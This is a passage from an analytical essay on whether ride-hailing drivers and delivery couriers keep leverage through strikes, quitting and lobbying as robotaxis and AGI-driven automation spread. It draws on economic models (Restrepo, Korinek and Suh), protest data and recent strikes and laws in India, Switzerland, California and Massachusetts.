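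Drivers' leverage also depends on who owns the robotaxis. If a rival owns them, a log-off strike against Uber sends Uber's customers to the rival, and some may not come back. Uber loses at least as much as it would have lost without robotaxis, so its drivers could still win concessions, at the risk of shrinking the company that gives them work. But the strike would hardly disrupt the city, so a mayor or legislature would have less reason to step in.

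### Work that nobody would miss

In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Restrepo (2025) asks what would happen to work across a whole economy if people developed artificial general intelligence (AGI) and computing power then grew without limit. He defines AGI as knowing how to do all economically valuable work with computers. This knowledge makes it possible to automate any job, but doing so isn't always worth the cost.

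His argument depends on a distinction between bottleneck and supplementary work. An economy can't keep growing unless its bottleneck work grows too or becomes infinitely valuable. His examples include feeding people, producing energy, delivering goods and policing. The amount of supplementary work can stay fixed while the economy grows, without the price of that work rising excessively. Supplementary work may include hospitality, crafts, design, the work of judges and academic economics.

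Restrepo proves that the economy eventually automates all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the supplementary work to themselves. The bottlenecks are automated because the supply of human labor stays fixed while computing power keeps growing. If only people delivered goods, for example, deliveries would hold back everything else, and it would soon be worth using computing power for them. This is Restrepo's answer to an objection based on David Ricardo's theory of trade, in which two countries gain by each specializing in what it does relatively best. That theory seems to imply that people should keep at least some of the bottlenecks.

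Automating the bottlenecks changes the way labor contributes to output. Before AGI, labor and machines make each other more productive, so economists often multiply them:

Y = Q^0.4 × L^0.6

Here Y is output, Q is computing power and L is labor. If half the workers stop, output is multiplied by 0.5^0.6, or about 0.66, so it falls by about 34 percent. The match with the figure in the strike example is a coincidence. A real economy would probably lose more at first, because firms could not quickly reorganize around the missing workers.

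After AGI, labor and computing power add up instead. In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, the equation becomes:

Y = A × (Q + cL)

Here c is the computing power needed to do one worker's job, and A is the output from one unit of computing power. Workers now count as extra computing power. If they make up 1 percent of the total in parentheses and half of them stop working, output falls by 0.5 percent. Restrepo writes that today the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working, whereas in the AGI world "we would not be missed."

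These percentages understate the effect on leverage, because employers do not pay people who are on strike. Suppose output is 100. In the first economy, workers earn 60 and the owners of the machines earn 40. If half the workers strike and wage rates do not change, output falls to 66 and the wage bill to 30, which leaves the owners 36, a tenth less than before. In the second economy, workers earn 1 and the owners 99. A strike by half the workers reduces both output and the wage bill by 0.5, so the owners still have 99. Restrepo does not model strikes, but this follows from his equation, because each worker is paid exactly what she adds to output.

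In Restrepo's model, the value of a worker's labor depends on how much computing power it would take to replace her. Suppose replacing an hour of an accountant's work would take 50 units of computing power, and each unit could produce $2 of output elsewhere. Her hour is worth $100, however large the economy becomes. Wages stay positive, but nearly all the growth goes to the owners of computing power, and labor's share of income tends to zero. If AI also does scientific research, each unit of computing power produces more over time, so wages can keep rising, but labor's share still tends to zero.

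Some supplementary jobs stay human because the workers earn less than it would cost to automate them. The survival of a human job therefore doesn't show that the worker has leverage. She may just cost less than a machine, as a driver might in a city where robotaxis are still expensive.

Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AGI automated any work. If they did not, some of them could set up a zone without AGI, produce as they used to and be better off. He admits that the argument fails if the zone needs land, energy or other scarce inputs, because it would have to compete with the AGI economy for them. Kulveit and colleagues fear absolute disempowerment in that situation. If the argument holds, people end up with higher total wages but no power to strike, which is much closer to relative disempowerment.

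The additive economy may be a long way off. Restrepo puts the world's present computing capacity at about 10^21 operations per second and a human brain's at somewhere between 10^15 and 10^18. Even at the low figure, eight billion brains have about 8,000 times the capacity of all computers. Labor would fall to 1 percent of the combined capacity only after computing capacity had grown about 800,000-fold. But this assumes that an AI system needs as much computation as a brain to do the same job, and better software could greatly reduce the growth required.

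Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a commentary on Restrepo's chapter, object that no amount of computing power could replace some workers, such as athletes, because people watch sport to see human effort. But they grant that an economy could grow without limit even if machines did only part of the work, so this objection barely weakens his account of growth. It gives even less reason to think workers would keep their leverage, since athletes could keep their incomes and still be unable to disrupt much by striking.

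They also question Restrepo's assumption that doubling labor and computing power doubles both output and the benefit to consumers. Scarce materials such as rare earth minerals could hold back growth. As people grow richer, they also spend more of their income on things like health care, education and entertainment. If they still want human nurses and teachers, labor might stay important for longer than he expects.

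Thompson and colleagues are less sure than he is that workers would gain. He compares full automation with no automation, but today's economy is already partly automated, and wages have tended to fall when machines took over workers' most expert tasks. The owners of AI companies might also gain so much political power that workers no longer earned the value they added to output. This seems to me the most serious problem for his wage result, which depends on competitive markets that powerful owners might not preserve.

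Their last objection is that Restrepo takes the growth of computing power for granted. Microprocessor performance improved by 52 percent a year from 1994 to 2003 but by only 4 percent a year from 2015 to 2018, although the parallel chips used for AI kept improving for longer. They cite a 2024 study of computer vision which estimated that employing people would remain cheaper than automation for decades in some tasks, even if the cost of automation halved every year. The study covers only one technology, but if similar delays are common, people could spend much of their lives in the transition, and what happens during it would matter more to them than the final outcome.

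### Wages that rise and then collapse

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models work as many very small tasks, ranked by how much computation a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a certain level, which rises over time, and only people can do the tasks above it. The tasks depend on one another, so a shortage of any one holds back the rest.

Automation has two opposite effects on wages in this model. It makes the economy more productive, because plentiful machines take over tasks that scarce workers used to do. It also pushes workers into a shrinking set of tasks. At first the productivity gain has the larger effect, and wages rise. Later so few tasks are left that some people have to do work that machines can do equally well. An additional worker is then worth no more than an additional machine, and wages fall to the value of that machine's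 work.

In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, the economy has ten units of machinery for each unit of labor. Wages rise until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks. They start to fall sharply at about 83 percent, and have fallen by about 85 percent when machines can do about 91 percent of tasks. Only people can do the remaining tasks at that point.

We can use the same equation to work out what a strike would cost. In the table, we assume that the remaining workers and machines move immediately to wherever they are most useful.

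| Tasks machines can do | Wage (final wage = 1) | Output lost if half the workers stop | Output lost if all stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 | 50% | 100% |
| 82% | 6.8 | 48% | 100% |
| 91% | 1 | 19% | 100% |
| 95% | 1 | 5% | 100% |
| 100% | 1 | 5% | 9% |

Workers keep some leverage after their wages collapse. When 91 percent of tasks are automated, wages have already collapsed, but a strike by half the workers would still cut output by a fifth. At 95 percent, a partial strike does little damage because the remaining workers can cover the tasks that only people can do, but a strike by everyone would still halt production. Workers as a group remain necessary until the last task is automated, although each of them has become easy to replace.

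Platform workers are in much the same position now. The model therefore gives some support for using gig work as a guide to the late part of the transition, but not to what comes after it. In the last row, even a strike by every worker reduces output by less than a tenth, and no driver or courier has yet worked under those conditions.

This depends on Korinek and Suh's assumption that all workers can do all tasks. If only a few people could do the last tasks left to humans, they would be hard to replace, and a small strike could stop everything. Borretti's truck drivers and dockworkers have this power. Korinek and Suh also consider a version in which workers differ in skill. In that version, a shrinking group at the top earns more and more while everyone else's wages collapse.

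The timing depends on how fast machines learn new tasks compared with how fast the economy builds machines. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios:

- In the business-as-usual scenario, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year and never finish. Output grows by about 2 percent a year, and wages keep rising.
- In the baseline scenario, machines can do everything within 20 years. Wages rise slightly at first and collapse before the end.
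- In the aggressive scenario, full automation takes five years, and wages collapse after about three.
- In the last scenario, AI automates a large share of tasks quickly but leaves a long tail of difficult ones. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, once there are enough machines to make labor scarce again.

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), a shorter account of these scenarios, notes that rapid automation can lower wages even if full automation never arrives. A collapse in wages is therefore weak evidence that they will never recover. The long-run result depends mainly on whether there will always be tasks machines can't do, which nobody knows. But if production needs minerals or land, and their supply is fixed, wages eventually fall to the return on machinery even in the business-as-usual scenario.

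Society could also reserve some tasks for humans. Korinek and Suh mention priests and judges, and show that enough such jobs could keep wages growing. In their baseline scenario, a government trying to maximize wages would start to hold automation back after about 14 years. The lost output would be small at first, but would eventually reach almost everything the economy could have produced. Losses that large might make the policy hard to keep, especially if rival governments had no such policy.

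A group of workers may see their pay fall gradually or suddenly, depending on what is limiting automation. Restrepo distinguishes a shortage of computing power from a shortage of good enough software. If robotaxis already drove well but cost too much, drivers' pay would adjust gradually as costs fell. If the software failed at something essential and engineers then solved the problem, pay could drop suddenly. His model assumes smooth markets in both cases, but what happens to drivers would also depend on the platform's decisions.

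### Drivers and driverless cars on one platform

Models of mixed fleets include drivers' decisions about whether to work on the app. *To Own or Not to Own?* (Li and Zardini, 2026) describes a common approach in which the platform controls its driverless cars directly, and they count as committed capacity. Drivers are flexible and join only if they expect to earn at least as much on the app as they could elsewhere. Their leverage in these models comes from leaving individually, with no collective strike.

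Francisco Castro, Jian Gao and Sébastien Martin applied this idea to New York City, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Uber’s Conundrum*. Their simulation uses 1.1 million trips taken between 11 a.m. and 1 p.m. on workdays in January 2020. With 13,000 drivers and no driverless cars, 93 percent of people who requested a ride got one. With 9,000 driverless cars and no drivers, 84 percent did. Each driverless car served more customers on average than a driver did, but there were 4,000 fewer of them.

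The period in between is more useful for thinking about leverage. The platform first gives its own cars priority, because it has already paid for them and would have to pay a driver for the same trip. Drivers earn less, and some quit before new cars can replace them. When service gets too poor, the platform favors drivers again so that fewer of them quit. Once it has bought enough cars, it stops using drivers.

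Drivers lose leverage, regain some and then lose all of it. In the strike example, leverage declined steadily because total capacity was fixed, but here drivers leave before the platform can replace them. They would probably gain most by pressing their demands in the middle of the transition, when losing them would hurt the platform most. Someone who saw their position improve at that point could easily mistake a temporary shortage for lasting security.

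The driverless cars also reduced service unevenly, because the platform sent them where demand was highest. Service fell by about 5 percent in Times Square and 13 percent in Stapleton, on Staten Island. Waits rose by about a minute in Times Square and by an average of 20 minutes in some suburbs. Losing drivers would therefore hurt riders most at the edges of the city. These results come from two midday hours before the pandemic and assume that one platform owns the cars and assigns the trips.

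Gao (2024) explains in his dissertation that a company tends to put its own supply first where there are plenty of vehicles, but may put flexible workers first where there are too few, because even a slight increase in supply can then make a large difference. Uber says it is short of drivers in most places, so by this reasoning many drivers might get favorable treatment early on, though only for as long as the shortage lasts.

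Winning higher pay could speed up workers' replacement. *Getting Out of Your Own Way* (Castro and Frazelle, 2024) presents a model in which higher wages for drivers can lead to fewer drivers on the road, because the platform responds by buying more driverless cars and the drivers then get fewer trips. According to Li and Zardini, the model assumes that driverless cars always get trips first. If a platform assigned trips differently, higher wages might not cause drivers to leave.

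*Regulating Transportation Network Companies with a Mixture of Autonomous Vehicles* (Ao, Gao and colleagues, 2021) finds a similar danger in minimum wages. In its model, calibrated to San Francisco, a carefully chosen minimum raises drivers' pay and creates more work for them, with little effect on passengers. If the minimum is set above a certain level, however, the platform replaces most drivers with driverless cars. The same minimum wage could therefore protect drivers while driverless cars are expensive but harm them once the cars become cheap.

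Ao and colleagues also tested a rule that bars driverless cars from picking up passengers in the busiest areas. Drivers gain substantially and service becomes more equal across the city, but passengers in those areas are worse off. The rule works because it makes drivers necessary again where the platform earns most. Ao and colleagues assume that passengers do not care whether a person is driving. Drivers would be in a stronger position if passengers preferred them, and a weaker one if passengers preferred driverless cars.

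Drivers fare better in some other models. UCLA Anderson Review mentions research in which driverless cars do not necessarily harm drivers and might even benefit them, depending on how the platform assigns trips. *The Impact of Automation on Workers When Workers Are Strategic* (Benjaafar, Wang and Yang, 2025) models drivers who decide whether to work and where to wait for fares, so they can leave a district full of driverless cars rather than compete there.

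Daehoon Noh, Tunay Tunca and Yi Xu studied a different kind of competition, between a company that relies on drivers and one that owns robotaxis. According to Maryland Smith Research's *Why Uber’s Business Model Gives it an Edge Against Robotaxis* (2026), they found that platforms such as Uber are likely to survive unless robotaxis become far cheaper to run. A platform that needs more cars can attract more drivers by lowering its fee rate. A robotaxi company has to buy the cars, and it can lose that investment in a price war.

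This is good news for drivers who want to keep working, but it may not give them much more leverage. The platform can adjust so cheaply because drivers supply the cars and bear the cost when there are too few passengers. But a platform with no cars of its own can't run without drivers, so a strike would send its customers to the rival. Noh, Tunca and Xu reach a more hopeful result for drivers than Castro, Gao and Martin largely because the platform in their model does not own the machines that could replace its workers. Real companies do not fit neatly into either model. Uber, for example, offers Waymo's robotaxis on its app alongside its drivers.

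Individuals might own the driverless cars instead. *Ride-Hailing Platforms*, a study by Siddiq and Taylor, examines how the cars' effects on platforms, drivers and passengers depend on who owns them. Tesla has said it wants customers to be able to add their own cars to its robotaxi network. A former driver who owned such a car could earn money without driving, and could join other owners in withholding their cars during a dispute. Some leverage would then remain after the driving work was gone, but only people who could afford a car would have it, and many drivers could not afford one.

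## What strikes and quitting have achieved on platforms

In the models, drivers' leverage depends on how many of them stop work and how easily the platform can replace them. Most cities have no robotaxis, so platforms there can only replace drivers with other people. Drivers and couriers in those cities have gone on strike many times, and they quit all the time, so we can look at what strikes and quitting have got them.

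### What news reports can count

Official statistics miss many of these strikes because they often leave out small stoppages and self-employed workers. Researchers at the University of Leeds instead built a database from news reports, the Leeds Index of Platform Labour Protest. *A global analysis of worker protest in digital labour platforms* (Bessa, Joyce and colleagues, 2022), a paper for the International Labour Organization, uses the index to study 1,271 protests in 57 countries between January 2017 and July 2020.

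The researchers began with 36 large companies in ride-hailing, food delivery, courier services and grocery delivery. They searched for the companies' names and words such as "strike" and "log-offs" in GDELT, a project that monitors online news around the world and translates it from more than 100 languages. For China, they also used data from China Labour Bulletin, which tracks labor disputes there. They coded each protest by hand, noting its date, place, type, size, length, organizers and causes.

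Strikes and log-offs made up 38 percent of the protests, demonstrations 36 percent and legal action 16 percent. The United States had the most protests, with 189, followed by China, India, the United Kingdom and Argentina. Pay was an issue in almost two-thirds of the protests. Informal groups of workers took part in about 80 percent, and unions in about 31 percent.

Deactivation was an issue in 5.5 percent of the protests, which is surprising given how many drivers lose their accounts. One reason may be that a driver who has lost her account has no work left to withhold. Umney, Stuart and colleagues (2024) analyzed the same data in *Platform Labour Unrest in a Global Perspective* and found two broad kinds of protest. Workers protesting about pay, hours and costs tended to organize informally and to strike or demonstrate. Protests about employment status, union representation, safety and deactivation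 more often involved established unions and legal challenges.

The two kinds overlap, and part of the difference is regional, since legal action was the most common form of protest in North America. But the pattern fits the idea that people turn to courts and regulators when stopping work would not help them. Everyone would be in roughly that position if nobody needed their labor. Deactivated drivers are still better off, because they can get help from unions whose other members can strike.

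Most of the strikes were small. Bessa and colleagues knew the turnout for 184 of them, and 113 of those involved fewer than 100 people. Another 40 involved more than 1,000 people, and 34 of these were in Asia and the Pacific. Of the 396 protests of all kinds whose length they knew, 331 lasted a day or less.

The typical log-off has been compared to what the industrial relations scholar Richard Hyman calls a demonstration stoppage, in which workers stop briefly to show how serious a grievance is. In a trial of strength, by contrast, workers stay out in the hope that the employer will give in first. A two-hour log-off may achieve everything its organizers wanted even if every customer gets a ride, but it doesn't show what a platform would concede to end a two-week log-off.

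The Leeds researchers did not record whether the workers won. Their closest measure was a category called institutionalization, which includes founding a union, forming a works council and signing an agreement with a platform. It accounts for 58 events, or 4.6 percent, so signed agreements were rare even if they made up the whole category. Workers may also have won informal concessions, such as the return of a bonus.

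Counting wins from news reports would be an unreliable way to measure how often strikes succeed. Suppose workers win 20 of 100 strikes in a year, and newspapers cover 15 of the wins and 25 of the losses. A reader relying on that coverage would put the success rate at about 38 percent instead of 20 percent. News reports can also miss wins. If a platform hears about a planned log-off and quietly restores a bonus to prevent it, the workers have won, but there is no strike to report.

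The Leeds team has since expanded the index to more than 2,000 protests, as two of the team's members explain in Arets's *How and why does the platform worker protest?* More cases give a better picture of where and why people protest, but they don't remove these biases. Small protests, protests in countries that restrict the press, and protests by people who work entirely online are still easy to miss.

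### Paying other people to work

Surge pricing raises pay whenever drivers are scarce, whatever the cause, so it can draw in replacements and weaken a log-off strike without any manager deciding to. Green European Journal reports that surges sometimes triple or quadruple pay, typically around concerts, football matches, heat waves and heavy rain.

Suppose 1,000 drivers normally work on a Friday evening for $20 an hour, and 200 of them log off for four hours. The platform raises pay to $25, and 200 people who were at home or driving for a rival come online, which returns service to normal. The extra $5 an hour for 1,000 drivers comes to $20,000 over the four hours, and customers may cover much of it through higher fares.

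If the strikers wanted a permanent raise to $25, granting it would cost the platform the same $5,000 for every hour of service at that level, or $500,000 a week for 100 such hours. The platform would therefore much rather pay extra for one evening than grant the raise, unless the drivers can keep repeating the strike. Each striker gives up $80 in normal pay, or $100 at the strike rate, so the more a strike raises pay, the more a driver loses by taking part.

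A platform that can set each driver's pay individually could break the strike for even less. In the example, everyone gets the raise, including 800 drivers who would have worked for $20 anyway. If the platform could pay $25 only to the 200 replacements, its extra cost would fall from $5,000 an hour to $1,000. Green European Journal describes an experiment in which drivers compared offers for the same trip and found different rates 63 percent of the time. It presents personalized offers only as a way to lower ordinary pay, but the same software could probably be used to break strikes too.

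Surge pay has limits because some customers will not pay the higher fares, so the platform can lose trips even if it finds enough drivers. Surge pay also works less well if nearly everyone who might drive is on strike, or if drivers at the rival company have logged off too. About a third of the protests in the Leeds Index targeted more than one platform. Bessa and colleagues also cite evidence that log-offs have occasionally caused serious malfunctions in an app.

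### New Year's Eve in India

Indian unions called delivery workers out on strike on December 25 and 31, 2025, two of the busiest days of the year. *India's gig economy* (Krishnan, 2026) describes a Zomato courier in Delhi who said he earned 700 to 900 rupees, or about $8 to $10, for a day of close to ten hours. A courier in Mumbai for Blinkit, a grocery service, slipped on a flooded road, broke his wrist and kept working. The strikers demanded a minimum monthly income of 24,000 to 40,000 rupees, transparent pay, an end to arbitrary account suspensions and a ban on ten-minute delivery.

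One union said more than 100,000 workers in 22 cities joined the strike on New Year's Eve, according to The Free Press Journal's *Swiggy, Zomato, Magicpin Report Record New Year's Eve Orders*. Inc42's *Delivery Platforms Log Record Festive Orders Despite Gig Workers’ Strike* puts the number at over 200,000. Deepinder Goyal, the founder of Eternal, which owns Zomato and Blinkit, said more than 450,000 couriers delivered a record 7.5 million orders for the two services that day. He thanked the police for keeping what he called a small number of "miscreants" in check.

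Goyal had good reason to play down the strike, and a record total could hide late deliveries or abandoned orders. But a record total is hard to reconcile with serious disruption. If all 100,000 strikers would otherwise have been delivering for Zomato or Blinkit, they made up about 18 percent of the couriers available to the two services. On the higher estimate, the share is about 31 percent. The true shares were probably lower, because many strikers must have worked for other companies.

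Before the strike, Zomato offered couriers 120 to 150 rupees an order between 6 p.m. and midnight, The Week (2025) reported. Six orders at that rate would pay 720 to 900 rupees, about what the Delhi courier made in a day. According to The Hans India's *Zomato And Swiggy Raise Incentives For Delivery Partners*, Zomato also relaxed its penalties for refusing orders, and its rival Swiggy offered up to 10,000 rupees over two days.

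Some publications credited this extra pay with defeating the strike. But Goyal said incentives were no higher than on previous New Year's Eves, according to afaqs (2026), an Indian marketing publication. We would need the rates from earlier years to check this. If he is right, the companies spent nothing extra because of the strike, though couriers who joined it still gave up the usual holiday bonuses. Otherwise, couriers did earn more because the companies needed them, but only those who worked, and only for a night or two.

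India also has many workers who could replace those who strike or quit. Krishnan writes that the gig economy has grown by absorbing surplus workers from farming and other informal work. A government think tank expects the gig workforce to reach 23.5 million people by 2029–30.

The workers did get one concession two weeks later. The labor minister, Mansukh Mandaviya, asked Blinkit, Zepto, Swiggy and Zomato to stop promising fixed delivery times, and all four agreed to remove the promises from their branding, according to Business Today (2026). Blinkit dropped "10 minutes" from its slogan. But The News Minute's *Blinkit drops 10-minute delivery claim, other platforms to follow suit?* points out that Blinkit had changed its advertising but not its deliveries.

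It is unclear how much the strike contributed to this change. Outlook Business says the strike largely prompted it. But *Centre pulls plug on 10-minute delivery*, a trade press report, describes a month of quiet pressure from the minister, which would mean he started in mid-December, before either strike. The strikes may have added urgency to his efforts.

Either way, the companies gave in to a minister on a day when they had enough couriers. If the strike helped, it did so by attracting publicity, though the minister may have cared partly because India's economy relies on millions of gig workers.

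### Strikes in 2026

Hundreds of app workers in Mexico City and five states stopped work for two hours on May 15, 2026, as part of an international stoppage. Labor Notes' *Mexico's Gig Workers Fight Efforts to Hollow Out Their Employee Status Win* (2026) lists their demands as fair rates, an end to unjustified deactivations and a collective agreement with companies such as Uber, Didi and Rappi. A platform can easily wait out a two-hour stoppage by a few hundred people, so the action probably served mainly to show support for the union and attract attention.

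Greek delivery workers went on strike for four hours on October 22. To Vima's *Greek Food Delivery Workers Stage Four-Hour Strike* (2026) reports that 14 unions took part, ahead of a December deadline for new European Union rules on platform work. The timing suggests that the strike was aimed at the government at least as much as at the platforms.

In Switzerland the dispute is about whether couriers will keep their jobs. The food delivery company Just Eat plans to dismiss most of its 700 riders and replace them with self-employed couriers, according to Schauwecker (2026) in *Just Eat? «Verhungert einfach!»*, an article in a newspaper published by the union Unia. Schumann (2026) reported in *Fertig geliefert! Jetzt spricht ein Just-Eat-Kurier Klartext* that dozens of riders walked out in Zurich on Sunday, November 8. Riders in St. Gallen struck that Friday. In *Just-Eat-Rider streiken jetzt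 auch in St. Gallen!*, also in the union's paper, Komposch (2026) accuses the company of making threats and hiring strikebreakers who did not know about the strike.

The riders were still striking at the end of November. According to *Rider streiken wieder und Zürcher Stadtpräsident macht klare Ansage* (2026), they opposed the dismissals and demanded a fair social plan, which usually means compensation and other help for people who lose their jobs. The mayor of Zurich had sent a video message.

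Of the strikes in this section, this one comes closest to a strike by workers facing replacement by machines, although other people would replace these riders. Just Eat still needs couriers but has decided that it does not need these riders as employees. A strike can disrupt its service until the change is complete, but after that the riders will have no labor to withhold. They therefore have little time to win better terms and good reason to seek political allies.

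Umney and colleagues use the sociologist Beverly Silver's distinction between new groups of workers, who often fight for a larger share of what they produce, and established groups, who fight to keep protections that employers or governments are taking away. The Swiss riders resemble the established groups, although they deliver food through an app like couriers who have never had such protections. Their strike also shows that workers don't always leave disputes over employment status to the courts.

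So far, there is little evidence here that strikes have forced platforms to give in by cutting off their service, so there are few victories that could falsely reassure us about a world without work. But these strikes were short and involved a small share of the workforce, which makes them a weak test of what drivers and couriers could win if most of them stopped working for a week.

### Quitting and turnover

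Workers can quit without an organizer and without fearing deactivation. Quitting can also affect a platform more than a brief strike does, because the workers may never come back. But a platform can keep operating even when many workers quit, as long as enough new people sign up.

Quitting can shrink a platform's workforce even without a strike. If the average driver stays for six months, a platform with 1,000 drivers loses about 167 a month and must recruit about 2,000 a year to stay the same size. If it then cuts pay and the average stay falls to five months, it loses 200 drivers a month at first. If it still recruits only 167 a month, its workforce eventually settles at about 833, a sixth smaller than before.

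The loss builds up over months, however, and the platform can respond at any point by raising pay or advertising for more drivers. High turnover therefore gives the remaining drivers leverage only if replacements are hard to find. When people are leaving one bad job after another and newcomers keep arriving, the platform may have both high turnover and low pay.

Uber's bonuses in places short of drivers are better evidence, because the company paid more when too few people were willing to drive. But drivers cannot easily make this gain last, since Uber can withdraw a bonus once enough of them have come back.

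People also quit for reasons other than pay. *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (Li, Liu and Sundararajan, 2026) mentions two examples. Many workers left TaskRabbit, an app for hiring people to do odd jobs, after it replaced its auctions with fixed hourly rates. When a car rental platform started setting prices for car owners, more of them left, even though the new prices raised their income. They may have cared more about keeping control than about the extra money.

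Platform data on quitting are easy to misread because drivers log off and return throughout the day. In *Frailty-Aware Transformer for Recurrent Survival Modeling of Driver Retention in Ride-Hailing Platforms*, Xu, Zhang and Miller (2025) used data from Toronto to predict when waiting drivers would log off. They call this driver retention, but a driver who logs off three times in a day and returns each time has not quit. Counting every log-off as an exit would overstate how many drivers quit.

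Their review of earlier research suggests that drivers end a shift and quit for good for partly different reasons. Drivers tend to end a shift when they reach an earnings goal, wait too long for a trip or get offers with distant pickups and low fares. In Toronto, the costs of licensing, insurance and vehicles could also lead them to quit. Drivers in financial trouble often keep working when they are tired or feel unsafe, while more financially secure drivers stop earlier. If the same is true of strikes, the drivers who most need higher pay may be the least able to join one.

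### How hours respond to pay

Economists use the labor supply elasticity to measure how strongly workers respond to pay. It is the percentage change in hours divided by the percentage change in pay. If a platform raises hourly pay by 10 percent and people work 20 percent more hours on its app, the elasticity is 2.

Higher pay might not bring more hours from people who are already driving. A driver who goes home once she has made $200 works ten hours at $20 an hour but only eight at $25. If most drivers did this, surge pay would reduce their hours and would have to attract newcomers to make up the loss. The studies that Xu and colleagues review find drivers stopping at earnings goals.

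Evidence from Lyft suggests that the response is positive overall. In February 2024, Lyft guaranteed drivers in some major US markets at least 70 percent of what passengers paid each week, after taxes and other external fees, which capped its platform fee rate at 30 percent. Lyft also began to show drivers how it divided the fare for each trip. Drivers elsewhere got the same terms three months later, so Li and colleagues could compare drivers in the Los Angeles market with drivers in two neighboring markets that did not yet have them.

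Their data covered about 47 million rides. They estimate that the change raised the weekly time drivers spent working for Lyft by 8.6 to 33.3 percent, depending on the method. Drivers also earned more per hour and per trip. Full-time drivers increased their hours more than part-time drivers did. Because Lyft changed pay and transparency together, we can't calculate an elasticity for pay alone from these figures.

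They do give a rough idea of how easily a platform could cover for strikers. If a strike bonus had the same effect on the drivers who kept working, an 8.6 percent increase in their hours could make up for a strike by about 8 percent of the workforce, and a 33.3 percent increase could make up for a strike by a quarter of it. The lower estimate of turnout for the New Year's Eve strike in India falls within that range, and the higher estimate is above it. But Lyft's drivers had weeks to adjust, and a bonus for one evening might raise hours by more or less than a permanent change would.

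As far as the study shows, no strike forced Lyft to make this change. Li and colleagues conclude that it did not reduce the platform's earnings, because having more drivers improved service, which attracted more passengers. Lyft could therefore gain by paying drivers more. It may also have wanted to discourage minimum pay laws, and Li and colleagues see such guarantees as a possible alternative to those laws. Drivers may therefore have benefited both because their work was valuable to Lyft and because lawmakers might have stepped in.

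Lyft supplied the data for the study but did not pay for it. A company has less reason to share records of a pay cut that drove people away, or of a raise that lost money. Studies that rely on company data may therefore make platforms' treatment of workers look better than it is, even when the researchers are independent and careful.

### Switching between apps

Many drivers can switch platforms by picking up a different phone. Li and colleagues report a preliminary result that people who also drove for rivals responded more strongly to Lyft's new terms. This suggests that some of the extra hours on Lyft replaced work on other apps rather than free time.

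Switching between platforms protects a driver much better against a pay cut by one company than against a cut across the industry. A driver might work 20 hours a week for Lyft and 20 for Uber. If Lyft raises its pay, she might move to 25 hours for Lyft and 15 for Uber. Lyft then gets 25 percent more hours from her, although she works no more in total. If Lyft cuts its pay, she can shift hours to Uber. But if both companies cut pay, she can escape only by driving less or finding different work.

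How much power a platform has over pay depends on how many hours it would lose by paying less. In the standard textbook model of an employer that sets a single rate for everyone, the most profitable rate is

pay = V × e / (1 + e)

Here V is what the platform earns from one more hour of work, and e is the elasticity of the hours people offer to that platform. If V is $30 and e is 2, the platform pays $20 an hour. If drivers switch easily and e is 5, it pays $25. It pays less than $30 in both cases because attracting one more hour means raising pay for all the hours it already buys. Personalized pay weakens the protection that easy switching gives drivers, because a platform that knows who will accept a low offer can pay that person less without losing the others.

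The same willingness to switch to whichever app pays more that can keep drivers' pay up in normal times also makes strikes easier to break. If a fifth of drivers log off, the platform needs 25 percent more hours from everyone else. To get them, it has to raise pay by about 12.5 percent when e is 2, but only about 5 percent when e is 5.

A strike against every platform at once would remove the extra hours supplied by rivals' drivers, but not those supplied by people at home. It would also leave strikers with no rival platform to work for. A strike against one platform is easier to afford, since drivers can work for its rival, and customers may follow them there. The struck platform then has to compete for drivers and passengers at the same time. Early results from Li and colleagues suggest that ride-hailing has increasing returns, so a platform that lost a tenth of its drivers' hours and a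 tenth of its ride requests would lose more than a tenth of its rides.

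## What lobbying has won, and the campaigns against robotaxis

Drivers who can't shut down a platform by logging off can still vote, join unions and lobby. Platforms lobby too, with far more money, but the drivers' side has still won some contests. Comparing those wins with its losses suggests what its influence depends on.

### Proposition 22

In 2019 California passed a law that made it much harder for companies to treat their workers as contractors. Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and other platforms wrote an exemption for themselves and put it to the state's voters in November 2020 as Proposition 22. Drivers would stay contractors but get some new benefits, such as guaranteed earnings of 120 percent of the minimum wage for time spent on trips, though not for time spent waiting for requests. The platforms spent about $200 million on the campaign, roughly ten times as much as their opponents, who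 were mostly unions. About 59 percent of voters approved the measure.

The unions were strong in the legislature, but the platforms bypassed it with a ballot measure. In the summer of 2020, Uber and Lyft also warned that they might suspend service in California rather than hire their drivers as employees. This threat was easier to carry out than a drivers' strike, because a company can switch off its app with one decision, while drivers have to persuade thousands of people to log off. It gave passengers and drivers who relied on the apps a reason to vote yes whatever they thought of the advertising, so it is hard to say how much the campaign spending affected the result.

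The platforms also made their victory hard to undo. Under Proposition 22, lawmakers need a seven-eighths majority to amend it.

### Bargaining rights for contractors

Four years later, unions in Massachusetts won a ballot measure of their own, with about 54 percent of the vote. It lets ride-hailing drivers unionize and bargain collectively while remaining contractors, as PBS explains. This time Uber and Lyft did not campaign against the measure, according to Insurance Journal's *Uber, Lyft Drivers in Massachusetts Form First US Ride-Share Union* (2026). They also had less to lose, because bargaining with contractors would leave their business model intact. The unions could therefore have won even if drivers had not become more powerful since 2020.

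GBH (2026) reported that organizers needed the support of only 25 percent of active drivers to form a union and got 32 percent. Reaching that threshold is much easier than organizing an effective strike, and drivers lose no pay by signing up for a union.

Massachusetts certified the App Drivers Union on May 22, 2026. According to the state Department of Labor Relations' *Rideshare Driver Unionization*, it is the exclusive union for drivers at Uber, Lyft and three smaller companies. Littler, a law firm, notes that the union did not have to win an election among drivers, and that nobody has yet tested this kind of state law in court.

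Bargaining for the whole industry helps the roughly 70,000 drivers because, if Uber and Lyft both have to pay more, neither loses customers to the other by agreeing to a raise. But a robotaxi company has no drivers to pay, so the same raise would give it an advantage over both. So far the drivers have won the right to bargain, but no raise. In November the union was still negotiating its first contract, and thousands of drivers rallied in Boston, according to CBS News' *Massachusetts Uber and Lyft drivers demand better pay, protections* (2026).

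California's drivers got a similar right through a deal in the legislature. Governor Gavin Newsom signed their bargaining law in October 2025, together with a law that Uber and Lyft wanted. The second law cut the companies' required coverage for crashes with uninsured drivers from $1 million to $60,000 per person and $300,000 per crash. Each side had something to trade, because the unions had allies among lawmakers and the companies wanted to change a costly insurance rule.

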